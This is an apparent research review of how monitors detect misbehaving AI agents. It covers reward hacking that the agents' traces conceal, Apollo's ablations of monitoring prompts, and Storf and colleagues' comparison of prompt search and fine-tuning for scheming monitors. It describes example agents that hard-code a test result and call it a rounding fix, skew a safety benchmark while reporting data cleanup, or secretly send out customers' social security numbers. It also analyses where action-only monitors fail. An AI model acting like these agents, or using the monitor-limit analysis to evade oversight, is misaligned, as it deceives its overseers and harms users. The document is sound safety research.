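The traces show why. In the length task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted number of words. In the judging task, they rarely discussed which company's model had written an answer. Scores can be low even when the prompt does not contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the length task fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23.

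Could a better monitor have caught more? There is a limit that applies to every monitor, however capable. Suppose that a fraction *r* of bad runs produce inputs that give them away, and that the inputs from the remaining bad runs look exactly like those from harmless runs. The monitor must then flag those remaining runs at the same rate as harmless ones, so that:

true positive rate ≤ *r* + (1 − *r*) × false positive rate

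If *r* is 0.2, no monitor can catch more than about 21% of bad runs at a false positive rate of 1%. Fine-tuning the monitor, averaging it with others or running it a hundred times can't raise this limit, because all of these use the same input.

The 18% is not this limit, however. Yan and Hewitt also gave each trace from a hacking model to the original, untrained model and let it write the answer. In the length task, the untrained model exceeded the word limit 85% to 93% of the time, although they had set the word limit so that only about a tenth of its normal responses would be longer. Something in the traces must therefore have led to long answers, even if no plan to break the word limit appeared in them. It seems to have been the number of topics listed. A monitor that took this into account could have done better, and GPT-5.6 Luna did catch more of these cases than GPT-4.1-mini.

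The judging task is harder. Its traces often ended with the scores that the model was about to give, so the monitor could see the biased verdict. But a single strong preference for a Gemini answer isn't suspicious, and a monitor that reads one run at a time can't make the comparison across many verdicts needed to reveal the bias. In the coding task, some models' traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor with little to check. When a trace contained a draft of the program, the monitor could check the draft and catch the error.

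Yan and Hewitt got a much larger improvement by changing the agent instead of the monitor. They had a model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs from the first training run and guess what the training had actually rewarded. They then trained the agent again with this description in half of its prompts, which taught it to mention the real goal in its trace. The monitor's average catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms, including some on control models that were doing the judging task as intended.

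A company would normally show its monitor the output as well as the trace, and that would help a lot on these three tasks. Counting words exposes the first hack, and running all the tests exposes the third. But a developer who had such a check would presumably have used it as the reward. In the cases that matter, there is no reliable test and the trace sounds entirely cooperative, so the monitor has to recognise from the output itself that something is wrong.

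## Apollo's test of which parts of a monitoring prompt matter

METR wrote one simple prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and didn't refine it, so its results don't show how much a better prompt would have helped. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) starts with a long, detailed prompt and removes parts of it to see which ones the monitor needs. Apollo has a practical interest in the answer because it is building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents that it advertises in *AI Agent Monitoring*.

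### Failures inserted into real coding sessions

The test needs trajectories with failures of every severity. Serious failures are presumably rare in ordinary coding sessions, so Apollo adds them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes using a language model to edit real sessions so that the agent commits a chosen failure at a chosen severity. A filter then removes implausible results, such as sessions in which a tool returns output although the agent never called it.

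Some of the sessions come from Apollo's internal collection. The others come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected from open-source developers who chose to log their work with coding agents. Apollo inserts five kinds of failure:

- exposed credentials, such as a password that the agent writes into source code
- exposed personal data
- ignored instructions, including corrections that the user makes halfway through
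- destructive deletions that the user didn't authorise
- other safety and security problems, such as a vulnerability in the agent's code or an action beyond its authority

The severity scale runs from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to an organisation). It measures harm rather than intent, so an agent that wipes a production database by mistake can still get a high score. Detecting sandbagging on MALT, by contrast, depended entirely on the agent's motive.

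Each judge reads the full trajectory and knows which kind of failure to look for, but not what the editor inserted or where. Apollo doesn't say whether the trajectory includes the agent's reasoning trace. Only about 6,600 of almost 18,000 sessions have one in the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, which came out after Apollo's study, so many of the judges probably saw none. Where a trace exists, it comes from an agent that never committed the failure, unless the editor rewrote the trace. The results therefore apply to prompting a judge that finds failures mainly in actions, and they can't show what the trace adds.

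### How the reference severities are circular

An edit can turn out more or less harmful than the editor planned, so the intended severity is only approximate. To get a better reference label, Apollo Research passes each trajectory through several models, which score it, review the scores and correct them in stages. Apollo tells these models what the editor inserted. It adjusted this pipeline until the severities matched its staff's judgement in 99 of 100 hand-reviewed cases.

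Language models thus produce the labels that Apollo uses to grade language models. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) acknowledges that training a well-calibrated monitor requires labels from a well-calibrated monitor. Apollo responds by giving the labelling models information that the judge lacks, and by using far more computation on each label than a company could use for routine monitoring.

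Both help, but the first helps less here than it did for Storf and colleagues, whose labels only recorded whether a trajectory contained scheming. Knowing that the editor inserted a hard-coded key shows that there is a failure, but does little to determine whether it deserves a 5 or a 7. The hand check is reassuring on this point, though matching can be a loose standard. In one case with a reference score of 8, Apollo says a 7 would also be justifiable.

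Models can also agree with each other and still disagree with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three people rate answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement among the people. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the figure was 88%. Averaging several models' scores moved the result closer to the models' consensus, not to the human ratings. Rating answers differs from monitoring agents, and scoring depends less on personal judgment when a rubric gives a concrete example for each severity. Still, a pipeline of several models could easily share a bias with the judge it is supposed to check.

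The circularity affects some of Apollo's findings more than others. As Apollo Research points out, the rubric helped produce the reference severities, so a judge without the rubric will naturally agree with them less. The same would be true of the reasoning steps if the labelling models followed them too, which Apollo doesn't specify. Findings that a cut made no difference are easier to trust, because the labels, if anything, favour the full prompt. If a judge does just as well without a section, that section probably wasn't contributing much.

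### Removing one part at a time

The full prompt has about 281 lines in 15 parts. The version for exposed credentials defines the failure and then gives the judge four steps. The judge first describes the context, including who will have access to the code. It then separates what the agent did from what the user pasted in. Next it goes through the session message by message, lists every credential and assesses each one. Finally it lists the aggravating and mitigating factors and uses a rubric to choose a score. The prompt ends with a complete worked example.

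Apollo Research tested the prompt on 1,094 trajectories, between 211 and 231 for each kind of failure, with three judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full prompt, their average mean absolute error was 0.975, or about one point on the ten-point scale, and their average Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.827. Apollo then removed one component at a time. Positive changes in error are bad, and so are negative changes in correlation:

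| Removed from the prompt | Change in mean absolute error | Change in Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity rubric | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Separating agent from user | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Aggravating and mitigating factors | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Definition of the failure | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Whole context step | −0.017 | +0.002 |
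| Lists of bad, acceptable and borderline cases | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Apollo estimates that changes of up to about 0.04 in error or 0.05 in correlation could be noise. The effect of cutting written reasoning is clearly above both limits, the effect of cutting the rubric is above the error limit, and the effect of cutting the worked example only just reaches the error limit. Cutting any one of the other five components has no detectable effect. The noise estimate accounts for chance variation in which trajectories were in the set, but not for the choice of judges or the wording of each cut.

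Apollo's test of removing written reasoning isolates the effect of that reasoning unusually well. Apollo left the steps in the prompt as criteria and kept the worked example without its reasoning, so the judge had nearly the same information as before but had to score straight away. This change hurt the judge's performance a lot, which fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues about long chains of dependent steps, because the judge must find every credential in a long session, work out who can read each one and then combine the answers.

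The damage was greatest for personal data (+0.406) and credentials (+0.371) and least for ignored instructions (+0.045). That last figure could well be noise, because results for one kind of failure are noisier than the average of all five. The judges were also poor at scoring ignored instructions with the full prompt, so written reasoning may have had less to contribute.

### Why the rubric sets the level of the scores but not their order

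Removing the rubric or the worked example seems to have an effect similar to making the judge score everything two points too high, which would make every score wrong but leave the Spearman correlation unchanged.

In the credentials rubric, a live key that the agent prints in its reply scores 5, because the key is now in the AI provider's logs. A key in a repository that all employees can read scores 7, and a production key in a public repository scores 9. A judge that has never been shown the rubric can still rank these cases correctly, using rough general knowledge of who can read what and what an attacker could do. But the score of 5 for the first case is a convention that the judge has to learn, because it can't be worked out from general knowledge.

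The worked example conveys the same convention, but for only one score. In it, an agent hard-codes the user's live payment key, prints it to the console and copies it into a configuration file. The example includes a score of 8 for this behavior and the reasons it isn't a 7 or a 9. Written reasoning differs because it also affects what the judge notices. A judge that overlooks the key will probably give the trajectory a 1, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking, and adjusting the scale would not move it back up.

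The rubric's usefulness therefore depends on how a company sets its threshold. If the company decides in advance to review every trajectory that scores 7 or more, a judge without the rubric may send it far too many or far too few. If it instead sets the threshold from the scores of known harmless runs, as METR did in its side-task evaluation, the threshold moves with the scores and the rubric should matter much less. This is only an inference from a correlation over the whole scale. Apollo's prompt study has no true positive rates at a low false positive rate, and a rubric could improve the ranking of the few trajectories near the threshold without changing the overall correlation much.

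Other evidence suggests that fixed criteria can affect ordering too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often judges contradict themselves when they compare several answers to the same question. This needs no reference labels, so it avoids Apollo's circularity. When the judge wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every comparison, two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%. Perhaps Apollo saw no such benefit because its judges always knew which kind of failure they were scoring, which already fixes most of the criteria.

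### Deleting several parts, or shortening all of them

Components that seem useless one at a time may only be redundant, so that the judge manages without any one of them but not without all. Apollo therefore also removed several at once, and separately rewrote the prompt to say the same things in fewer words:

| Version of the prompt | Share of original length | Change in mean absolute error | Change in Spearman correlation |
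|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps reasoning, rubric, example and agent–user separation | 66% | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Keeps reasoning, rubric and example | 59% | +0.059 | −0.009 |
| Keeps reasoning and example | 52% | +0.161 | −0.005 |
| Keeps reasoning and rubric | 41% | +0.191 | −0.029 |
| Keeps reasoning only | 34% | +0.471 | −0.021 |
| Compressed rewrite | 45% | +0.044 | −0.014 |
| Short rewrite | 26% | +0.064 | −0.014 |
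| Very short rewrite | 12% | +0.173 | −0.053 |

A third of the prompt can be removed with almost no loss of performance. Beyond that, the rubric and the worked example are partial substitutes. Starting from the version with reasoning, rubric and example, removing the rubric adds 0.10 to the error and removing the example adds 0.13, but removing both adds 0.41. Either one gives the judge some indication of what the scores mean, and without them the prompt gives none. Judges given neither still ranked the trajectories about as well as before, with a change in correlation that was within the noise. This is stronger evidence than the single removals that the level of a judge's scores can shift without much change in their order.

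Condensing the prompt worked better than deleting parts of it. The compressed rewrite, at 45% of the original length, added 0.044 to the error, while deletions that left 52% and 41% of the prompt added 0.161 and 0.191. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of compression, because each of those deletions removed either the rubric or the example, and the compressed version kept both. The short rewrite is a fairer comparison because it also lacks a worked example, though it keeps a terse version of everything else. At 26% of the original length, it added only 0.064.

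So a prompt writer with limited space should probably cover every topic briefly. But Apollo wrote each version only once, and the results vary a lot between kinds of failure. The short rewrite was worse than the full prompt by 0.362 on credentials and better by 0.149 on ignored instructions. Some of this variation may be due to chance differences in wording, which is a reason to test many versions automatically.

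Compressing the prompt usually saves little money. The credentials prompt is perhaps 4,000 tokens long. At the earlier example price of $1 per million input tokens, compressing it to 45% of its length saves about 0.2 cents per trajectory, while reading a 20,000-token trajectory costs 2 cents. Compression saves a larger share of the cost when trajectories are short, since the prompt then makes up much of the judge's input.

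### When to pay for the judge's own reasoning

Written reasoning is more expensive than a long prompt because providers charge more for output than for input. At $5 per million output tokens, 1,500 tokens of reasoning cost 0.75 cents, over three times what the compression saves. Many recent models can also reason before they start their answer, and providers charge for this native thinking too. Apollo had switched it off in the experiments above. It then tested whether native thinking could replace the reasoning that the prompt asks for, and measured the mean absolute error of each combination:

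| Native thinking | Full prompt | Prompt without the reasoning procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.975 | 1.305 |
| Medium | 0.982 | 1.091 |
| High | 0.994 | 1.056 |

With the full prompt, native thinking didn't help. Without the reasoning procedure, it recovered about two thirds of the loss at the medium setting and four fifths at the high setting. The prompt without the procedure lacks everything up to the rubric, including the definitions of good and bad practice, so it is shorter than the prompt in the clean test of written reasoning. The remaining gap of 0.062 at the high setting could therefore come from the missing instructions rather than a weakness of native thinking. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only 0.020.

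These judges need to reason once, and it doesn't matter much whether they do it in their written output or in native thinking. The short rewrite, a 74-line prompt that asks for written reasoning, had an error of about 1.04 with native thinking off. The 67-line prompt without the procedure had an error of 1.06 with native thinking on high. The cheaper option is whichever uses fewer output tokens, but Apollo gives no token counts for this experiment.

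Smaller judges are a partial exception. In its study of sixteen judges, Apollo Research had each judge score about 2,900 trajectories with native thinking off and again with it set to high. Although the prompt already required a detailed written rationale, native thinking raised the Spearman correlation of several small judges by 0.06 to 0.09. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.69 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72. Frontier judges hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, while GPT-5.5 improved only in mean absolute error, by 0.05, and cost an extra 10 cents per trajectory. Weaker judges don't always benefit, since in the prompt study native thinking with the full prompt did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three judges tested.

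Outside agent monitoring, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that prompting strategies improve judges without native thinking but leave them well behind judges that have it. Apollo's procedure may do better than these strategies because it tells the judge exactly what to look for and in what order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also favours native thinking, reporting that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b contradicted itself less as its reasoning effort increased.

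Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that the benefit of thinking depends on the subject. They had small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers, with and without native thinking. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the judge worse, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The room for improvement also shrank as the models got larger, much as in Apollo's results.

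Zhang and colleagues therefore train a router that decides for each case whether the judge should think. Their full method also guards against a change in the mix of cases after training. Without that safeguard, and leaving aside a term that adds some randomness, the best policy under a fixed budget is to turn thinking on when:

accuracy with thinking − accuracy without > λ × (cost with thinking − cost without)

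λ is the minimum gain in accuracy required from each extra unit of spending, and it rises as the budget tightens. Under this rule, a company using a frontier judge with Apollo's full prompt would rarely pay for native thinking. A company with a small judge often might, but it would still have to compare that cost with the cost of using a better judge.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that larger monitors did better at reading the output of GPT-5 Thinking, and that reasoning monitors improved with more effort. These results seem to conflict with Apollo's, but OpenAI's monitors had to answer harder questions about the agent's reasoning, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Apollo's judges mostly look for visible damage, and with the full prompt they write a long analysis before they score. OpenAI's reference labels also come from sources such as controlled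 changes to the agent's environment and measurable properties of its output, so they depend less on other models' opinions of severity.

OpenAI also varied what the monitor could see. With o4-mini as the monitor, detection improved faster with extra reasoning effort when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning trace than when it saw only actions and answers. Native thinking may therefore help more than Apollo's results suggest when a company shows its monitor the full trace and wants to know why an agent acted as it did.

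## Prompt search and fine-tuning compared on the same scheming data

Apollo varied a single carefully written prompt. Storf and colleagues tried many different prompts, had people and software refine the best of them, and then fine-tuned a monitor on the same training data. Their main results all come from monitors that see only an agent's actions, because they assume that future reasoning traces will be unreliable. In a separate test, they also gave monitors the traces. Detection improved when an agent revealed its secret task in its reasoning without matching evidence in its tool calls, though they didn't quantify the improvement. A method that seems not to help in the main results might therefore still help a monitor that reads the trace.

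### Invented trajectories for training, real ones for testing

Storf and colleagues count an agent as scheming only if it both pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and deliberately hides this. Clear examples are rare, so they developed their monitors on 2,000 trajectories written by language models, 1,000 with each of two methods.

In the first method, STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole trajectory, including simulated tool outputs. Claude Sonnet 4 rates its realism from 1 to 10, and Gemini revises anything below 7, usually three or four times. At first, Claude's critiques would flag the misbehaviour itself as unrealistic and Gemini would remove it, so the trajectory no longer contained any scheming. Storf and colleagues fixed this by instructing the models to leave the misbehaviour out of the critique.

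In one STRIDE trajectory, a researcher asks an agent to run a new safety benchmark on two models. The agent finds 58 duplicate questions, and where the copies have different difficulty ratings it keeps the one rated easier, so both models look safer than they are. It reports this to the researcher as an improvement in data quality.

In the second method, Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent and another makes up the output of the agent's tools. In one example, the agent speeds up a financial company's database but also sets up a "monitoring" job that sends customers' social security numbers to an outside server every 15 minutes. Gloom can also generate harmless agents that are told to be clumsy or make accidental mistakes, so that a monitor can't do well by treating every error as scheming.

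The 7,500 test trajectories come from ControlArena, a collection of sandboxed environments from the UK AI Security Institute, where the tools really run. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of them. There are five environments:

- AgentDojo, with office tasks such as email and banking
- BashBench, with work on a Linux command line
- an infrastructure-as-code environment, where the agent configures cloud services
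- RogueEval, where the agent edits code that runs or evaluates models
- SHADE-Arena, with longer digital tasks such as managing an inbox over a simulated workday

The reference labels come from checks in the environment. Storf and colleagues leave out the side-task runs that failed, because these checks can fail to distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that ignored the instruction. The test therefore covers only successful scheming. Failed attempts could be easier to catch if they are clumsy, or harder if the agent gave up before doing anything visible.

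### Choosing among fifteen prompts

For the prompt search, Storf and colleagues asked six frontier models for two monitoring prompts each and wrote three more themselves. They ran all 15 prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the synthetic trajectories. They picked the best combination of prompt and model for each dataset, then ran those two combinations on ControlArena.

The winning prompt on Gloom had a partial AUROC of 0.853 on the test set, and the one on STRIDE had 0.866. This means the monitors caught about 85% and 87% of the scheming trajectories, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A one-line prompt that only asks for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 got 0.735. The winning STRIDE prompt was one of the three handwritten prompts that Storf and colleagues had included as lower bounds.

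These results are encouraging because the monitors had never seen a trajectory from ControlArena. But a prompt's rank on synthetic data only roughly predicted its performance on the test set. Storf and colleagues compared the worst, median and best prompts from each search, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor. Among the STRIDE prompts, those ranked higher also did better on the test set. Among the Gloom prompts, the top-ranked one did somewhat worse than the median one, although the error bars overlap. The Gloom search seems to have been much more useful for weeding out bad prompts than for choosing between good ones.

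The search is also fairly cheap. Running 45 combinations on both datasets takes about 1.2 billion input tokens, based on median trajectory lengths. At $1 per million tokens, that is $1,200, or about a cent per trajectory if the company then monitors 100,000 of them. The three models actually cost more than that, and Storf and colleagues left out Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as too expensive. But a company that has already chosen one model needs only a third of the runs.

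### Refining the winner

Storf and colleagues then tried to improve the prompts further, starting with manual edits. They grouped the monitor's mistakes by theme and looked for other monitors that had judged the same trajectories correctly. They used those monitors' reasoning to work out which instruction was missing. They wrote five versions of the prompt, with the new instruction ranging from a hint ("Consider checking for") to a strict rule ("You must always flag"), and kept the one with the best partial AUROC on separate validation data. They stopped after at most three rounds because further changes did more harm than good.

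They also used two automated optimisers. In GEPA, a second model diagnoses the monitor's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps several prompts with different strengths, not just the one with the best average score. MIPROv2 builds a pool of instructions and worked examples, then selects the next combination to try based on the results so far.

Both optimisers need a measure of success for each trajectory, but partial AUROC can only be calculated for a whole dataset. Storf and colleagues therefore set them to maximise correct verdicts, with a cut-off at a score of 5. This measure misses some improvements. If a harmless trajectory's score falls from 10 to 7, partial AUROC can improve, but the verdict is still wrong. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, though, because refinement by hand used partial AUROC directly and also levelled off.

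Starting from the winning prompts, these methods produced only one statistically significant gain on the test set, from human refinement on STRIDE. The other results were flat or worse. Three methods and two datasets give at least six comparisons, so the one gain could be luck. Storf and colleagues treat it as an isolated result, but also as a hint that STRIDE can support more optimisation than Gloom.

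Some prompts showed signs of overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. On Gloom, refining the winning prompt by hand improved its training score but not its test score. One prompt written by GEPA contains separate rules for areas such as content moderation and recruitment. These may well be sensible lessons from particular synthetic scenarios, but they have little to do with fixing shell scripts or configuring cloud servers.

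Storf and colleagues also say that changing a prompt to fix one kind of mistake tends to cause another. An instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" affects how the monitor reads every trajectory, including the many in which an agent deletes files for good reasons. They recommend collecting varied prompts from several frontier models, testing them on synthetic data and choosing the best, without optimizing further.

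This advice depends on starting with a good prompt. Refining the one-line prompt by hand on Gloom raised its partial AUROC on the test set from 0.735 to 0.895, the highest of all the paper's prompts. The prompt that the search selected on Gloom scored 0.863 in the same list of recommended prompts. That list gives slightly higher scores for the selected prompts than the main results do, so the comparison is safest within the list. The refined prompt is only a few lines long and names five signs of scheming, as well as some things that aren't scheming, such as polished work and going beyond the task with approval.

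The top-scoring prompt was chosen from many by its score on the test set, so part of its lead is probably luck. It still shows that refinement can do at least as well as a search. The two methods seem to reach about the same performance, and a company that has used either one already has most of the available gain.

### Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6

Fine-tuning could in principle avoid the problem with prompts, because training can change how a monitor treats one kind of case while leaving its treatment of others mostly unchanged. Storf and colleagues tested this in a pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, comparing an untuned baseline with prompt selection, human refinement, GEPA and fine-tuning. All five monitors used the same model and read the same test trajectories, without reasoning traces. Their costs per transcript should therefore be close, differing only with the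 length of the prompt and of the monitor's own reasoning.

Selecting a better prompt raised Kimi's partial AUROC by 0.19, to about 0.91. None of the other three methods improved on that significantly. The best fine-tuned version scored 0.907 (95% interval 0.897 to 0.916), and the interval for prompt selection was 0.897 to 0.917. These intervals are narrow enough that a gain of more than about 0.02 would probably have shown up.

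The separate results for each environment are less uniform:

| Method | BashBench | AgentDojo | Cloud configuration | RogueEval | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.977 | 0.731 | 0.922 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Selected prompt | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.749 | 0.784 |
| Human refinement | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.788 | 0.739 |
| GEPA | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.737 | 0.826 |

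Selecting a prompt helped greatly in AgentDojo, RogueEval and SHADE-Arena but hardly at all in BashBench and cloud configuration, where the untuned monitor was already good. After selection, AgentDojo also had almost no room left for improvement, so any advantage of fine-tuning would have to appear mainly in RogueEval and SHADE-Arena. The fine-tuned monitor scored slightly below the selected prompt in RogueEval and 0.042 above it in SHADE-Arena. Storf and colleagues regard the four optimised methods as essentially tied in every environment, with more noise in RogueEval and SHADE-Arena.

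The pilot also dropped every trajectory over 24,000 tokens, which removed 45% of SHADE-Arena and at most 5% of any other environment. Long trajectories are probably harder, so Kimi's 0.91 on SHADE-Arena doesn't show that it is a better monitor than Claude or Gemini, whose scores of 0.853 and 0.866 include them. The comparison between the five methods is still fair because all of them used the same filter, but it can't show whether fine-tuning helps a monitor find a few bad steps in a very long trajectory.

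### How the monitor was trained

The training itself was basic, as Storf and colleagues acknowledge. Every harmless trajectory had a target score of 1 and every scheming trajectory a target score of 10. In one version, the monitor learned from the score alone. In the other, the training example also contained reasoning that the original Kimi model had written about the trajectory, but the training objective ignored the reasoning and covered only the final answer:

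loss = −log p(correct score | instructions, trajectory, reasoning)

The loss is small when the monitor assigns a high probability to the correct score. The loss leaves out the reasoning, so it doesn't directly train the monitor in what to look for or how to interpret what it finds. The monitor mostly learns to turn the same reasoning it would have written before into a different score. In other studies where fine-tuning did help, the monitors also learned from explanations.

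The version trained on scores alone scored 0.903, compared with 0.907 for the other version, and it still scored 0.902 when Storf and colleagues switched off its thinking at test time. This result comes from a single training run, but it matters for a company on a fixed budget because a monitor that skips its reasoning produces far fewer output tokens. If 1,500 tokens of reasoning cost 0.75 cents, as in the earlier example, dropping them would cut the cost of monitoring a 20,000-token trajectory by about a quarter. We would also need to test the selected prompt on the original model with thinking switched off to know whether fine-tuning is the reason the monitor kept its score without thinking.

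Storf and colleagues trained the monitor with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A matrix W becomes W + cBA, where c is a constant and B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Their shorter dimension, called the rank, was 32 in the pilot. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at this rank trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

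Using LoRA did not necessarily limit the monitor's performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines, whose training service the pilot used, describes conditions under which LoRA performs about as well as training all the weights. It also reports that LoRA works worse when applied only to attention layers. The pilot applied it to all linear layers.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is a more serious concern. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and warns that people who overlook this often conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Storf and colleagues tried five rates and chose 0.0000005, a twentieth of the highest rate they tried. At that rate, the monitor did best on the validation data after 20 steps of 32 examples each, by which point it had seen at most 640 of the 2,000 training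 trajectories.

They had good reason to choose such a low learning rate. At the two highest rates, the monitor fitted the training data much more closely, but its partial AUROC on validation data soon fell sharply. By step 80 at the highest rate, about 87% of its scores were either 1 or 10. It had learned to copy the two target values, so the ten-point scale was almost a yes/no verdict again, and that format did much worse in the same paper's tests.

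The low learning rate may therefore result from the targets. A monitor trained on graded scores could perhaps have trained faster and for longer without losing its ability to rank trajectories. Storf and colleagues mention this possibility, along with higher LoRA ranks, training all the weights, and reinforcement learning with a reward closer to partial AUROC. They describe their result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do for Kimi. That seems right, since they tested one model, one LoRA configuration and a short list of learning rates. Their result shows that a simple fine-tuning run doesn't automatically beat a good prompt, but it doesn't rule out a substantial gain from a better run.

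### Why the methods level off

One possible explanation is that the synthetic data is too narrow or full of artefacts, so optimisation soon starts to fit patterns that occur only in invented trajectories. The overfitting is consistent with this, and Storf and colleagues suggest that the data is good enough for selecting good prompts but not for finer adjustments. Poor data would also explain why fine-tuning levelled off, since it used the same trajectories. But they optimised all their monitors on synthetic data, so their results can't show whether more realistic training data would have raised the plateau.

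Another possible explanation is that prompting itself is limited. When people refined prompts by hand, fixing old mistakes kept causing new ones, and an optimiser that only rewrites instructions can't avoid this problem. If this explanation were right, fine-tuning should have outperformed prompting, but it didn't. That result is only modest evidence against the explanation, because the fine-tuning was so basic.

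The agents' actions may also contain too little evidence. An agent that weakens a firewall rule as a secret side task can leave the same line of configuration as one that weakens it carelessly, and no monitor that sees only actions can then tell them apart, however well it is optimised. This would explain why such different methods produced such similar results, and it fits the finding that reasoning traces helped when the actions alone didn't reveal the scheming.

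The earlier limit on what any monitor can catch also puts a bound on how much evidence can be missing. If *r* is again the share of bad trajectories that look different from harmless ones, averaging that limit over false positive rates from 0 to 0.20 gives:

partial AUROC ≤ *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.10

A partial AUROC of 0.866 is therefore possible only if *r* is at least 0.85, so at most about 15% of the scheming trajectories in the test can be indistinguishable from harmless ones. If missing evidence fully explains the plateau, the true share must be close to 15%.

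The Kimi results suggest that this explanation isn't quite complete. Human refinement beat GEPA by 0.133 on RogueEval but lost to it by 0.094 on SHADE-Arena, although both monitors read the same trajectories. If these differences are more than noise, each method missed evidence that the other used, so neither reached the limit in both environments.

The most direct test would be to repeat the search and the fine-tuning with the reasoning traces included. If every method then settled at a clearly higher level, missing evidence would be the main cause. The test would need new training data to replace at least STRIDE, whose instructions forbid the scheming agent from ever mentioning its real goal, even in its reasoning. A monitor trained on STRIDE would therefore have little chance to learn what an incriminating trace looks like.

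## Monitors trained on explanations: SHADE-Arena and a reasoning-trace study

The fine-tuned Kimi monitor learned only which score to give. A monitor can also learn from explanations of why a trajectory deserves its score. Three groups of researchers have tried this since mid-2025, and all report gains. In two of the three cases, though, most of the gain disappears when the trained monitor is compared with a well-prompted one.

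### What the monitor learns to write

Take the coding agent that hard-coded the total for invoice 4471 so that its test would pass. A training example could pair that trajectory with any of these targets:

- a label: "bad"
- a score: "8"
- an explanation that ends in a score: "The agent writes that returning the expected total would make the test pass. It then adds a line that applies only to invoice 4471 and tells the user it has corrected the rounding. Score: 8"

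Supervised fine-tuning makes the target text more probable. For an explanation, the loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(explanation | instructions, trajectory) − log p(score | instructions, trajectory, explanation)

An explanation might be 50 tokens long and the score only one, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the explanation. The monitor is trained to pick out the passage about the expected total and connect it to the message to the user. It also learns the explanation writer's mistakes and habits. It has to write an explanation every time it is used, which takes more compute than returning only a score.

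Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs. The good report could be the explanation above, and the bad one could read: "The agent found a rounding error, corrected it and confirmed that the test passes. Score: 2". Define a report's gain as the increase in its log-probability since DPO began. The loss is then:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of good report − gain of bad report))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the constant β sets how much the gap affects the loss. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training raises the good report's log-probability by 2 and lowers the bad one's by 1, the loss falls to 0.55.

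Pairs are most useful when the two reports differ in the way that matters. Here the bad report repeats the agent's own account of what it did as if it were true, a mistake real monitors make. DPO also works on bare scores, with "8" preferred to "2", but such a pair adds little information to the label. If the good reports in a dataset are usually longer, DPO may simply teach the monitor to write longer reports.

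### Explanations written by people

SHADE-Arena, which appeared in June 2025, tests whether agents can complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches. The agents could plan in a scratchpad that the monitor didn't see, so the monitor had to rely mainly on their actions. The best prompted monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Storf and colleagues later used SHADE-Arena in their own tests.

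The SHADE-Arena researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on monitoring responses written by people, and it improved on tasks that were not in the training data. Testing on new tasks was sensible, because memorising the details of the training tasks would not have helped with them.

But beating untuned GPT-4o is a low bar for a company that could write a better prompt or switch to a better model. In the Kimi pilot, fine-tuning also produced a large gain on SHADE-Arena, but selecting a better prompt produced most of the same gain.

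Explanations written by people are also expensive. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to read a trajectory and write a good response, each example costs $20, and 250 cost $5,000. The other two groups therefore had models write the explanations.

### Reports with quoted evidence

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics. They added a cue to each prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it or metadata that indicated it. If the model switched to the cued answer, they counted it as misbehaviour. The monitor read the question, the model's reasoning trace and its response.

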